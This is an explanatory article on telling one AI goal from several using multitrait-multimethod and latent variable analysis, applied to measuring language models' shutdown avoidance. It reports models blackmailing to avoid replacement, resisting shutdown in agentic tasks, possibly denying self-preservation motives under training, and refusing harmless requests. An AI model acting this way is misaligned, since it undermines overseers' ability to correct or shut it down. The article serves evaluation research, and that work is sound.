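# Telling several AI goals from one goal measured badly: multitrait-multimethod and latent variable analysis

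## Why measures of a language model's goals can disagree

Multitrait-multimethod analysis and latent variable analysis are statistical techniques for finding out what a set of measurements has in common. Psychologists developed both because they cannot observe traits such as anxiety or extraversion directly. They rely on test answers, ratings by acquaintances and records of behaviour, which often disagree. These measures may disagree because they capture different things or because they capture one thing badly. In multitrait-multimethod analysis, researchers measure several traits, each in several ways, and compare the correlations between the scores. In latent variable analysis, they fit a statistical model in which a few unobserved variables account for the correlations among many observed scores.

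Researchers who study large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, now have the same problem when they measure goals. They can ask a model about its goals, watch what it does when it controls software tools, or examine its internal activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. Most of the evidence so far is about what models say and do around shutdown, which is only indirect evidence about a goal of avoiding it.

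Measures based on a model's statements, behavior and activations can disagree, as they do for Google's Gemma-3-27B-it. *Disentangling Self-Preservation in Language Models* reports that only 11.4% of Gemma's responses affirmed self-preservation. Yet in a scenario where it faced shutdown and replacement, one intervention on its activations cut its rate of blackmail by 46 percentage points, so it must have resorted to blackmail in at least 46% of runs without the intervention. The evidence from its activations is ambiguous. When the researchers removed a direction in activation space associated with refusing requests, the share of affirming responses rose to 61.4%. Training may have hidden a goal of surviving, or the removal may have made Gemma readier to affirm almost anything. The direction that reduced blackmail, which the researchers had taken from responses to Zen koans, was also separate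 from the representation that lined up with self-preservation.

### Constructs, indicators and methods

A goal of avoiding shutdown is a construct, an unobserved property that researchers try to measure. "Goal" here means only a lasting tendency to bring about or prevent some outcome across situations, and implies nothing about consciousness. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, contrast constructs with criteria, which can be measured directly. Whether a language model disabled a shutdown script on a given run is a criterion. Researchers have to infer a goal from such results, and the further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs.

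An indicator is one observed score, such as an answer to a question or the outcome of a scenario, that researchers use to estimate a construct. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a small language model chooses between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. KEEP is the indicator here, and a self-preservation objective would be the construct. The paper treats KEEP as a self-preservation-like response but states that the choice does not demonstrate a self-preservation objective, motive or intention.

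A method is a way of measuring, such as a questionnaire, observed choices in agentic tasks (where the language model acts through tools over many steps), or a probe (a small statistical model that turns activations into a score for some concept). In statistics, a trait is a construct on which respondents differ. Here the respondents are language models and the trait is usually a goal.

### The parts of a score

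Measurement theory splits a score into three parts:

score = trait + method effect + random error, or X = T + M + E

For a measure of shutdown avoidance, T is how strongly the model aims to avoid shutdown. A language model with a high T should tend to favor staying in operation whether it is answering a question or running a task. E is the part of the score that changes when a researcher repeats the same test. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may resort to blackmail in one run and not in the next. M is anything else that systematically raises or lowers scores under one method, and each of the three methods has plausible sources of it.

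Training is the most obvious possible source of error in questionnaires. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety training teaches language models to deny self-preservation motives when asked directly. This can distort correlations across language models if some developers train the denial more strongly than others. Equal training would lower all scores together and leave the correlations intact. The interviewer can also affect the answers. In tests reported in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the language model's rating of its own circumstances differed by 0.85 points on a seven-point scale between interviewers who led in a positive direction and those who led in a negative one.

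In agentic tasks, measures may disagree because of how researchers build the scenario. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes an experiment in which thirteen language models worked through mathematics problems and learned partway that continuing would trigger their shutdown. Some resisted. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traced Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance in this kind of environment to a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be the main task, and the resistance vanished once the prompt stated that complying with shutdown came first. Thorstad reports that clearer instructions ended the resistance in three leading language models. So did a prompt saying that a more capable system was about to replace them, which is hard to reconcile with a strong goal of surviving.

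Results from blackmail scenarios are more open to dispute. Anthropic has written that Claude Opus 4's aversion to shutdown drove it to misaligned behaviour in fictional tests when it had no other options. This explanation attributes the behaviour to T, but the lack of other options is a feature of the test. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes this point about one set of experiments in which a harmful act was the only way to preserve the goal. It concludes that the evidence cannot yet separate self-preservation from simpler patterns that the scenario design triggers.

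The surrounding text affects a probe's readings. Anthropic's probes for emotion concepts gave more positive readings for Claude Mythos 5 when the question opened with a line explaining that the company's model welfare team was asking. Those probes did not measure goals, but a probe for a shutdown-avoidance goal could easily have the same weakness.

### Reliability, and what it leaves out

If the trait (T), method (M) and random error (E) parts of a score X are uncorrelated across language models, their variances add: Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(M) + Var(E). Reliability is the share of variance that is repeatable, [Var(T) + Var(M)] / Var(X). Suppose trait differences account for 40% of the variance in a questionnaire score, method effects for 30% and random error for 30%. Reliability is then .70, which many psychologists would accept, although less than half of the variance comes from differences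 in the goal.

The experiment by Migliarini and colleagues shows how far the two can diverge. They gave 23 language models 1,000 decisions about whether to replace an AI system with a slightly better one. Each model faced every decision twice with the same performance figures, once playing the old system and once playing the new one. The self-preservation rate is the share of decisions in which the model recommended keeping the old system when it played the old one and installing the new system when it played the new one. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4.

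The paper reports the spread over repeated runs for 18 of the language models. The variance between these models is about 394 squared percentage points, and the average variance between runs of the same model is about 21, so the reliability of a single run is about .95 and random error matters little here. But a model that argues for whichever side its prompt assigns would also consistently get a high rate, even if it had no goal of surviving. The reliability estimate also applies only to the test under fixed settings. When the researchers switched off Qwen3-8B's step-by-step reasoning, its rate rose from 41.6% to 85.6%.

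### Why agreement between questionnaires and agents needs showing

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, make the fullest case against inferring a model's behaviour from its answers. They use "agent" to mean a language model inside a scaffold, which is software that feeds it information, stores its memory and turns its output into actions. Using a questionnaire to judge how safe a model will be assumes that its responses carry over to how it behaves inside a scaffold. They argue that this assumption would hold only if responses carried over despite several large differences between the two settings.

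The most obvious difference is in the inputs. Their example questionnaire item states that the language model's weights (the learned numbers that define it) will be retired tomorrow and that the model could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it will. An agent in the same position would receive office chatter about lunch, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about upgrading to a new version, and a list of deployment files. It would have to work out from these that it was about to be replaced, and nothing would label the situation as a moral choice.

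The possible actions also differ. A respondent picks from two or three options, while an agent builds long sequences out of small steps, each of which may look harmless, and adjusts them as results come in. Processing differs because the scaffold prompts the language model to plan and lets it carry information from one step to the next. In one study, a simple scaffold raised success on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%, and in other work, language models that refused harmful requests in chat carried them out as agents.

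They also argue that an unreliable measure cannot be valid. Language models often change their answers when the wording changes but the meaning does not. If two wordings of the same situation lead to opposite predictions of what the language model would do, at least one prediction is false.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the evidence is preliminary and that the question is empirical. Part of their evidence concerns capability and misuse rather than goals. A difference in average behaviour is also compatible with a strong correlation between questionnaire answers and behaviour as an agent. If every language model behaved worse as an agent than in chat, but the ones with the worst answers still behaved worst as agents, the questionnaire would rank them correctly. Averaging over many wordings can also reduce some of the unreliability, though Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt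 that it helps much where the behaviours differ in kind rather than degree. Their argument does establish that anyone who treats answers as a stand-in for conduct has to show that the two are correlated. Studies that compare them have found sizeable gaps.

### Attenuation

A correlation, once someone has produced it, will usually understate the agreement. Random errors in two measures have nothing to do with each other, so they add nothing to the covariance of the scores. They do enlarge the variance of each score, and a correlation is a covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances. The result is attenuation:

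observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Suppose that the repeatable parts of a questionnaire score and an agentic score correlate at .80 across language models, and that the reliabilities of the two scores are .70 and .50. The square root of .70 × .50 is .59, so unreliability lowers the observed correlation to about .80 × .59 = .47. Even a true correlation of 1 would be observed as .59. Dividing the observed correlation of .47 by .59 corrects for unreliability and recovers the .80.

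The correction is only as accurate as the reliabilities used in it. If the researcher had set them too low, at .50 and .30, the corrected value would be about 1.2, which is impossible. For language models, the reliabilities are often missing. Anthropic reports that the emotion probes most closely related to Claude Mythos 5's ratings of its own circumstances correlated with them at up to .40. These correlations are across interviews with one language model and come from the best of 57 probes. If probe and rating each had a reliability of .50, a correlation of .40 would correct to .80, which would suggest that they measure nearly the same thing. If each had a reliability of .90, it would correct to .44, which would suggest only a loose association.

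"True" in this formula covers everything repeatable, including method effects. Even after the correction, two questionnaires will correlate too highly if the model habitually responds to both with denial, and a questionnaire and a task will correlate too weakly if their method effects are unrelated.

### Four explanations of one low correlation

Suppose a questionnaire and a set of agentic tasks, both meant to measure shutdown avoidance, correlate at .30 across language models. That correlation could arise in at least four ways.

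| Explanation | Repeating the same test | Changing the method | One way to get .30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One construct with random error | Scores jump about; averaging many runs steadies them | Agreement climbs towards 1 as runs accumulate | Reliability of .30 for both measures |
| One construct with method effects | Scores repeat | Agreement stays low however many runs there are | Variance in each score: 30% trait, 60% method, 10% error |
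| Several constructs, each reliably measured by its own method | Scores repeat | Agreement stays low, at the level of the correlation between the constructs | Constructs that correlate at .33, reliabilities of .90 |
| No stable construct | Scores repeat only while wording and setting stay fixed | No steady pattern; a rewording can matter as much as a new method | A true correlation of zero and a chance result |

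Measures may disagree by chance because samples are small. With 20 language models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of .30 runs from about −.16 to .66.

Retesting rules out the first explanation, random error, with fairly little effort. If the self-preservation rate, which has a reliability of about .95, correlated at .30 with a questionnaire of reliability .80, correcting for random error would raise the correlation only to .34.

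Retesting is less useful against the fourth, since a language model that always picks its likeliest next word will give the same answer to the same prompt every time, whether or not the answer reflects anything lasting. The retest therefore has to vary the wording and the setting. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview warns that self-reports may repeat phrases memorised from training data, perform the feelings that training rewarded, or follow the framing of the prompt. Over repeated interviews, Claude Mythos 5's positions were highly consistent, and it commonly answered that it did not feel particularly negative about Anthropic withdrawing it from service. At the end of a long simulated therapy session, though, it wrote "Don't stop running me". Because Anthropic picked that transcript to illustrate how far the language model can drift from its usual character, it shows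 that the answer can change but is little evidence of how often. Anthropic reports that such drift is rare.

Method effects and separate constructs are the hardest pair of explanations to tell apart, because with only two scores both lead to the same equation, in which each score has a repeatable part that the other lacks. One researcher may call the part unique to the questionnaire a trained habit of denial, while another calls it a separate goal of seeming untroubled. Retesting cannot decide between them, though experiments that manipulate the supposed artefact may. Measuring more traits helps. If a habit of denial affects the whole questionnaire, it should also affect answers about acquiring resources or deceiving users, so questionnaire scores for quite different goals should rise and fall together across language models. There is no reason to expect this if the construct concerns only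 shutdown.

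## How to read a multitrait-multimethod matrix

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed the standard design for separating a trait from the way psychologists measure it. A researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and correlates every pair of measures across respondents. The multitrait-multimethod matrix is the table of these correlations.

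The design treats each test as a trait-method unit, meaning that its scores reflect both a trait and the procedure used to measure it. A questionnaire on shutdown avoidance measures the same goal as an agentic test of shutdown avoidance, and it uses the same format as a questionnaire on any other goal. A researcher can compare these two kinds of overlap to estimate how much of a score comes from the goal and how much from the format.

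### Four kinds of entry

Suppose researchers study three goals in a set of language models: avoiding shutdown, deferring to developers and winning user approval. They measure each goal with a questionnaire, with choices in agentic tasks and with a probe of internal activations. Each model then has nine scores, and the matrix for the whole set contains nine reliabilities and 36 correlations.

| Kind of entry | Example | Number |
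|---|---|---|
| Reliability (same goal, same method) | Shutdown questionnaire, taken twice | 9 |
| Same goal, different methods | Shutdown questionnaire with shutdown choices in agentic tasks | 9 |
| Different goals, same method | Shutdown questionnaire with deference questionnaire | 9 |
| Different goals, different methods | Shutdown questionnaire with deference choices in agentic tasks | 18 |

Correlations between measures of the same goal by different methods are the evidence of convergent validity. According to Campbell and Fiske, they should be significantly different from zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. They should also be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither goal nor method. For example, a shutdown questionnaire should correlate more strongly with choices about shutdown than with choices about pleasing users. Campbell and Fiske found that published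 tests often failed this second requirement, though they admit it may seem too obvious to state.

A harder requirement is that two methods of measuring one goal should agree more closely than one method's scores for two different goals. If they don't, the scores depend more on the method than on the goal. The correlations between goals should also follow the same pattern under every method. If language models' scores for shutdown avoidance and deference are negatively correlated in questionnaires, they should be negatively correlated in agentic tasks too. All of these comparisons concern discriminant validity, except the initial check that the same-goal correlations are large enough.

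Few of the published matrices Campbell and Fiske collected did well. In data from 1934, students' ratings of their peers' courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, while the courtesy ratings correlated at only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The word-association test was unreliable, at .28, and the peer ratings had reliabilities of .82 and .80. Correcting for random error raises the .13 to .27 and the .74 to .91, so the raters barely distinguished courtesy from honesty.

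The best personality data in the article came from 124 trainee clinical psychologists, who rated themselves and the teammates they had lived with for six days. Across 22 traits, the correlation between self-ratings and teammates' ratings of the same trait ranged from −.07 to .46. By that standard, a correlation of .30 between a questionnaire and an agentic test would be unremarkable.

### Why one goal is not enough

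With several goals in the study, researchers can divide the method part of a score, M, in two:

X = T + M + S + E

M is now only what a method adds to the scores for every goal. A tendency to agree with any statement would raise all three questionnaire scores, and a more capable language model might pursue any goal more successfully in agentic tasks. S is specific to one goal under one method. For example, something might affect a model's answers about shutdown without affecting its answers about deference or its choices about shutdown.

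A study that measures only shutdown avoidance cannot separate M from S, however many methods it uses. Suppose each measure has a reliability of .80 and the measures correlate at .30. The trait then accounts for 30% of the variance and random error for 20%. The remaining 50% could all be M, a bias shared by everything measured with the same method, or all be S, variance specific to each measure of shutdown avoidance. The study would produce the same .80 and .30 either way. Measuring a second, unrelated goal with the same methods separates the two possibilities, because the questionnaires for the two goals would correlate at .50 if the remainder is M and at zero if it is S.

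Measuring several goals by a single method leaves a different ambiguity. In a 1957 study of 57 people, attitudes towards father and boss correlated at .64 in interviews. Campbell and Fiske remark that this correlation, seen on its own, might have seemed to confirm a general attitude towards authority. But attitude towards the boss in the interviews correlated at −.10 with the same attitude on a checklist of traits, so the checklist did not confirm that the interviews had measured it.

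In a letter to the psychologist Lee Cronbach that he never sent, Campbell asked how anyone could distinguish construct validity from reliability without using different apparatus. He wrote that whatever can be known in only one way has "untestable validity". Thompson (2026) quotes the letter in *William Wimsatt, Donald Campbell, and the Idea of Robustness*.

### Noise, method bias and separate constructs

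The entries of a matrix can be calculated from the variance of each part. If every score has a variance of 1, the correlation between two scores equals their covariance. If all the parts are also uncorrelated, including the three goals with one another, this correlation equals the total variance of the parts the two scores share. *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* (Maul, 2013) gives the general formula, in which trait and method contributions add up in the same way.

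- Two runs of the same test have T, M and S in common, so the reliability is the sum of their variances.
- Scores for the same goal under different methods have only T in common.
- Scores for different goals under the same method have only M in common.
- Scores for different goals under different methods have nothing in common and correlate at zero.

The table applies these rules to three invented cases. The last two rows correct for random error by dividing each correlation by the reliability, which is the same for all nine scores within a case.

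| | Noise | Method bias | Separate constructs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance from the trait (T) | .28 | .30 | .05 |
| Variance from the method (M) | .02 | .50 | .10 |
| Variance specific to one goal under one method (S) | 0 | 0 | .65 |
| Variance from random error (E) | .70 | .20 | .20 |
| **Reliability** | .30 | .80 | .80 |
| **Same goal, different methods** | .28 | .30 | .05 |
| **Different goals, same method** | .02 | .50 | .10 |
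| **Different goals, different methods** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same goal, different methods, corrected | .93 | .38 | .06 |
| Different goals, same method, corrected | .07 | .63 | .13 |

The full matrix for method bias is below. Q, A and P stand for questionnaire, agentic choices and probe, and the reliabilities are in parentheses.

| | Q shutdown | Q deference | Q approval | A shutdown | A deference | A approval | P shutdown | P deference | P approval |
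|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q shutdown | (.80) | | | | | | | | |
| Q deference | .50 | (.80) | | | | | | | |
| Q approval | .50 | .50 | (.80) | | | | | | |
| A shutdown | .30 | 0 | 0 | (.80) | | | | | |
| A deference | 0 | .30 | 0 | .50 | (.80) | | | | |
| A approval | 0 | 0 | .30 | .50 | .50 | (.80) | | | |
| P shutdown | .30 | 0 | 0 | .30 | 0 | 0 | (.80) | | |
| P deference | 0 | .30 | 0 | 0 | .30 | 0 | .50 | (.80) | |
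| P approval | 0 | 0 | .30 | 0 | 0 | .30 | .50 | .50 | (.80) |

The correlation between two measures of one goal is almost the same under noise (.28) as under method bias (.30), but the rest of the matrix differs. Under noise, the reliabilities are low and scores for different goals hardly correlate, even when they come from the same method. The measures capture one goal badly, and the remedy is more data. Averaging ten runs cuts the error variance from .70 to .07, which raises the correlation between methods to .28 / .37 = .76.

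With method bias, averaging ten runs raises that correlation only from .30 to .37. Each measure still contains some information about its goal, because .30 is well above the zero correlation between scores that share neither goal nor method. But questionnaires on unrelated goals correlate at .50, so a researcher who looked only at questionnaires would conclude that the goals are related.

When the measures reflect separate constructs, the correlations between them are all low, although each measure gives repeatable scores. The shutdown questionnaire then measures neither what the agentic tasks measure nor a habit that affects answers on all the questionnaires. We would expect this pattern if, for example, what a model says about shutdown and how it acts when facing shutdown depended on separate dispositions.

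S can also be an artefact. If developers train language models to deny wanting to survive, but do not train their answers about deference or approval, the training affects only one questionnaire. Its effect then contributes to S, and the matrix cannot distinguish it from a separate construct. Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart (2015) discuss factor models that allow method effects to differ between traits in this way in *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models*. These models can estimate the size of S, but deciding what it consists of takes other evidence.

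The same matrix can also appear when there is no stable construct, if researchers estimate reliability by repeating the identical test instead of varying its wording. Campbell and Fiske write that two methods may fail to converge because one or both do not measure the trait. They also list a possibility similar to the one here, that the trait has no unity and each response tendency is tied to incidental features of its own test.

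Real matrices can be harder to read when entries are missing. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compares two ways of extracting psychological profiles from text. The two methods' scores for the same trait correlated at .06 on average, and correlations between different traits were similarly low. The paper takes the low correlations between different traits as a sign that neither method systematically confuses distinct constructs, but two sets of random numbers would also produce low correlations everywhere. The matrix contains only correlations between the two methods and no reliabilities, so readers cannot use it to tell noise from distinct constructs.

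### When goals or methods are related

The invented cases assume that the goals are unrelated, but avoiding shutdown and deferring to developers are probably related. If they correlate at −.40 in the method-bias case, every correlation between a shutdown score and a deference score changes by −.40 × .30 = −.12. The correlation becomes .50 − .12 = .38 within a method and −.12 across methods. The difference is still .50, the variance from the method. Campbell and Fiske use the same comparison to estimate method variance. In their invented example, two traits correlate at .51 within one method and .22 across methods, and they attribute the difference to the method.

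A method effect can raise scores for one goal and lower them for another. A tendency to agree raises all the questionnaire scores, but a tendency to appear safe would lower the score for avoiding shutdown and raise the score for deference. These two questionnaire scores would then correlate at −.50 in the method-bias case, which a researcher could easily mistake for a real conflict between the goals.

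Methods can also be related. If researchers train a probe on a language model's own questionnaire answers, the probe's readings may inherit the bias in those answers. The shared bias then raises every correlation between the probe and the questionnaire, including those for the same goal. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommend judging same-trait correlations by how far they exceed the others in their block instead of by their absolute size.

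Even a correlation of zero between different goals measured by different methods can mislead. Suppose two goals correlate at −.50 and the method effects of the questionnaire and the probe correlate at .30. In the method-bias case, the goals contribute −.50 × .30 = −.15 to this correlation and the methods contribute .30 × .50 = .15. The sum is zero, the same result as if the goals were independent and the methods were too. The correlated method effects also raise the correlation between the two measures of one goal from .30 to .45, though neither measure has improved. Campbell and Fiske advise including at least two traits that should be independent in theory, and choosing methods that give no reason to expect shared biases.

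Correlations also depend on how much the respondents differ. If all developers trained their language models to be about equally deferential, deference scores would vary little, and their reliabilities and correlations would be low.

A study can establish discriminant validity only relative to the traits it includes. Campbell and Fiske compare this to proving that something does not exist, since the next trait someone adds may turn out to be inseparable from the original. For example, separating shutdown avoidance from deference and approval-seeking would not show that it is distinct from a drive to finish the assigned task. Google DeepMind traced Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown to such a drive.

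### Formal tests and latent correlations

Campbell and Fiske meant their guidelines to aid judgment. They thought summary statistics were neither necessary nor appropriate at the time, because they wanted psychologists to improve their tests rather than grade them as if they were finished. They expected a careful look at the matrix to show which methods to replace and which concepts to define more clearly. Thompson is less optimistic, observing that the matrix gives no specific guidance on how to improve a test. For instance, it can show that a questionnaire correlates with no other measure without showing which of its questions are at fault.

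*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) identifies several weaknesses in the original guidelines. The guidelines rely on observed correlations, which random error distorts, and include no formal significance tests. The line between traits and methods is also often unclear.

Random error distorts the matrix most when some measures are more reliable than others. Suppose that, without random error, questionnaire and agentic scores for shutdown avoidance would correlate at .60, and questionnaire scores for shutdown avoidance and deference at .50, so the goal matters more than the method. If the questionnaires have a reliability of .90 and the agentic test .40, the observed correlations are .60 × √(.90 × .40) = .36 and .50 × .90 = .45, which makes the method appear to matter more.

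Marsh and colleagues replace the observed correlations in the matrix with correlations between latent factors. They measure each combination of trait and method with several indicators and fit a model with one factor per combination. Random error in one indicator is unrelated to the other indicators, so it does not enter the factor. If every indicator has a loading of .80, two indicators of the same factor correlate at .80 × .80 = .64. If indicators of two different factors correlate at .32, the factors themselves correlate at .32 / .64 = .50. Applying this method to language models would require several questions, several agentic scenarios and several probes for each goal.

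Latent correlations remove random error but not method effects. A factor behind several shutdown questions still contains T, M and S, so researchers have to compare the entries. In the three invented cases, the latent correlations would be roughly the corrected values: .93 against .07 for noise, .38 against .63 for method bias, and .06 against .13 for separate constructs.

Marsh and colleagues then turn each guideline into a test. They might subtract the average correlation between different traits measured by the same method from the average correlation for the same trait measured by different methods, and estimate a standard error for the difference. The software accounts for the correlations coming from the same respondents and the same factor model. The approach also avoids the estimation failures common in factor models with separate trait and method factors.

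They recommend at least three indicators per factor and more than 200 respondents. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), which includes a multitrait-multimethod matrix for language models, has 25 models as respondents. With 25 respondents, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of .50 runs from about .13 to .75, so that correlation would be hard to distinguish from the .30 it needs to be compared with.

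Their other change is to give traits and methods equal standing. Campbell and Fiske had already noted that one tester's unwanted response habit may be the trait another tester wants to measure. In their example, "social intelligence" did not emerge as a separate trait across tests of memory, comprehension and vocabulary. When they instead treated those three as the traits and social and abstract content as the methods, comprehension and vocabulary showed some validity. Similarly, if a language model's agentic scores for several goals rise and fall together, one researcher may interpret the pattern as a nuisance in the test and another as a disposition that appears only when the model acts.

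### An example from school subjects

Marsh and colleagues illustrate their approach with data from 18,047 eighth-grade students in four countries. The traits are self-concept (how good students think they are at a subject), intrinsic motivation, extrinsic motivation, achievement and aspirations. Five school subjects take the place of methods: mathematics, physics, chemistry, earth science and biology. This gives 25 factors and 300 correlations between them.

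For example, self-concept in mathematics and self-concept in physics correlated at .51. Self-concept in mathematics correlated at .20 with extrinsic motivation in physics, which differs in both trait and subject, and at .35 with extrinsic motivation in mathematics, which differs only in trait. The same-trait correlation was therefore higher by .31 (standard error .012) and .16 (standard error .015).

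| Correlations between factors | Average |
|---|---|
| Same trait, different subjects | .43 |
| Different traits, same subject | .39 |
| Different traits, different subjects | .15 |

On average, the traits pass every comparison, but the correlation for the same trait in different subjects (.43) is only .04 higher than the correlation for different traits in the same subject (.39). For someone interested in subjects rather than traits, the .39 is the evidence of convergence. It is .24 higher than the .15 for different traits in different subjects, but .04 lower than the .43. Any increase in the traits' margin on this last comparison reduces the subjects' margin by the same amount. The traits also related to one another in much the same way in every subject, with correlations above .8 between the subjects' patterns.

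The overall average passes the comparison narrowly, and only because of achievement scores, which correlated at between .68 and .82 across subjects, far more than scores for any other trait. For the four traits that students reported in a questionnaire, the average correlation in the published matrix is .35 for the same trait in different subjects and .55 for different traits in the same subject. These four traits clearly fail the comparison, but the overall average does not show this.

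The subtraction used in the invented cases also turns these averages into shares of variance. Different traits in different subjects correlate at .15, so 15% of the variance reflects students scoring high or low on everything. Subtracting .15 from the other averages leaves 28% for traits and 24% for subjects. The remaining 33% belongs to particular combinations of trait and subject, the counterpart of S. Some of it may be random error, since achievement and aspirations each had only one indicator per subject.

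Marsh and colleagues examined the high achievement correlations further in their supplement, *Multi-Domain-Multi-Construct (MDMC) Paradigm*. They split each test into halves and treated the halves as two methods. Halves of the same science test correlated at .63 on average, only slightly higher than the .61 between tests of different sciences, so the .63 is little evidence that the tests measure physics or chemistry in particular. Mathematics and science were easier to tell apart, correlating at .50 on average.

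## Self-reports compared with observed behaviour in language models

Studies comparing language models' self-reports with their behaviour have mostly measured conversational style, personality and safety-related conduct, not goals. The most thorough is *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, by Juan Manuel Contreras. Earlier studies used questionnaires written for people. If a language model's extraversion score fails to predict its behaviour, the model's self-reports may be uninformative, or extraversion may be the wrong way to describe it. Contreras therefore wrote 300 new items about tendencies that vary between language models, such as refusing harmless requests.

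Of these items, 240 are statements that the language model rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The other 60 describe a situation and offer four possible responses. Each of the 25 language models answered every item 30 times, always in a new conversation. Contreras then ran an exploratory factor analysis, which groups items whose scores rise and fall together, on the 240 statements. It produced five factors covering 100 of them:

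- responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the problem)
- deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment)
- guardedness (caution, and refusing ambiguous requests)
- boldness (original and opinionated answers)
- verbosity (preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help)

To observe behaviour, Contreras sent each language model 20 everyday requests, five times each, which gave 2,500 responses. In one request, a user plans to boil an expensive steak and asks for thoughts. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the responses on five statements, one per factor. Three language models rated all 2,500 on the same statements, except that none rated responses from its own developer's models. A program also counted words, disclaimers and other features of the text.

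| Factor | Self-report with humans | Self-report with AI judges | Humans with AI judges | Reliability of human ratings | Self-report with humans, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 | .71 |
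| **Average** | .09 | .13 | .51 | | |

Agreement between human and AI judges averaged .51, so the language models differ in ways observers can see. Agreement between self-reports and human ratings was only .09 (95% confidence interval −.07 to .18).

The self-reports do no better on discriminant validity. Within the questionnaire, deference correlated at −.64 with guardedness, and responsiveness at −.63 with boldness. Both correlations are stronger than any between self-reports and human ratings of the same factor. Self-reported guardedness also correlated at .46 with a model's average response length, while self-reported verbosity correlated with it at only .12.

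### Guardedness and verbosity

The failure for guardedness is the hardest to explain as measurement noise. The human ratings had a reliability of .62 and the questionnaire scores hardly changed between runs, so perfect agreement would have produced a correlation of about .78. The observed correlation was −.14. Llama 4 Maverick's questionnaire score for guardedness was slightly below average, but human raters placed it 1.9 standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6's questionnaire score was 2 standard deviations below average, and the raters placed it slightly above average.

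Contreras suggests that training may lead language models to call themselves careful however they behave, though this would change the models' ranking only if the effect varies between them. Another possibility is that most of the requests, such as one to explain the difference between a crocodile and an alligator, gave little reason for caution. On the four requests meant to elicit guardedness, self-reports and human ratings correlated at .35, although the interval includes zero (−.05 to .62).

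Verbosity is the exception, with a correlation of .40 that rises to .71 after correcting for random error in the human ratings. The correction doesn't make the estimate more precise, and the interval around the .40 runs from −.18 to .70. The verbosity factor also changed considerably when Contreras left out OpenAI's four language models.

The verbosity score seems to predict unrequested extras rather than length. It correlated at .35 with the number of offers of further help and at .12 with the number of words. Word count correlated at .44 with human ratings of verbosity and at .87 with the AI judges' ratings, so the AI ratings were close to a measure of length alone.

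### Disagreement within self-report

The questionnaire's two formats also gave different results. Contreras had written both statements and situations for each of twelve candidate tendencies. Across language models, scores from the two formats for the same tendency correlated at −.067 on average. Some of this difference may come from the particular situations chosen, since there were only five per tendency. Still, a researcher who had used only the situations would have ranked the models quite differently from one who had used only the statements.

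Changing the wording seems to matter less than changing the format. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) measured two constructs in 41 language models. One is willingness to claim distress, loss of control and other experiences that developers train language models to disclaim. The other is a tendency to describe themselves in terms of warmth, absorption and meaning. The researchers used a set of original items, a set of paraphrases and a set of new items about the same themes. Scores for the same construct correlated at .84 across the sets, and scores for different constructs at .27. But models gave ratings in all three sets, whereas they had to make a choice in Contreras's situations.

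Ratings may correlate partly because of a general tendency to agree with statements. In Contreras's scoring key, disagreeing with any of the 29 items raises the responsiveness score, including one item about treating instructions as a mere starting point and another about following them exactly. Agreeing raises the boldness score both on an item about stating things plainly without qualification and on one about adding reminders that individual situations differ.

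Deference scores rise when a language model disagrees with the items, and guardedness scores rise when it agrees, so a habit of agreeing would make the two correlate negatively, as they do. The same applies to responsiveness and boldness. The verbosity items mostly describe the same kind of behaviour, which may be why that factor does better. Plisiecki and colleagues found direct evidence of a habit of agreeing in a larger sample of language models. Their two scales correlated at .36, but this fell to .03 once they controlled for how often a language model agreed with opposite statements.

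### A test for a single common factor

With three measures of the same construct, a researcher can test whether one factor accounts for all the agreement between them. Suppose self-reports, human ratings and AI judges' ratings all depend on one factor, with loadings *s*, *h* and *j*, none of them negative. If nothing else connects the measures, their correlations are products of the loadings:

- self-report with humans: *s* × *h*
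- self-report with judges: *s* × *j*
- humans with judges: *h* × *j*

Multiplying the last two gives *s* × *h* × *j*². No loading can exceed 1, so this product is at most *s* × *h*. The correlation between self-reports and human ratings must therefore be at least as large as the product of the other two correlations.

For responsiveness, that product is .32 (.53 × .59, calculated before rounding the inputs), but the observed correlation is only .18. A single factor could reproduce all three correlations only if *j*² were .53 × .59 / .18 = 1.74, which would give the judges' ratings an impossible loading of 1.32. Random error in the human ratings can't explain the shortfall, because it lowers *h*, which appears on both sides of the inequality.

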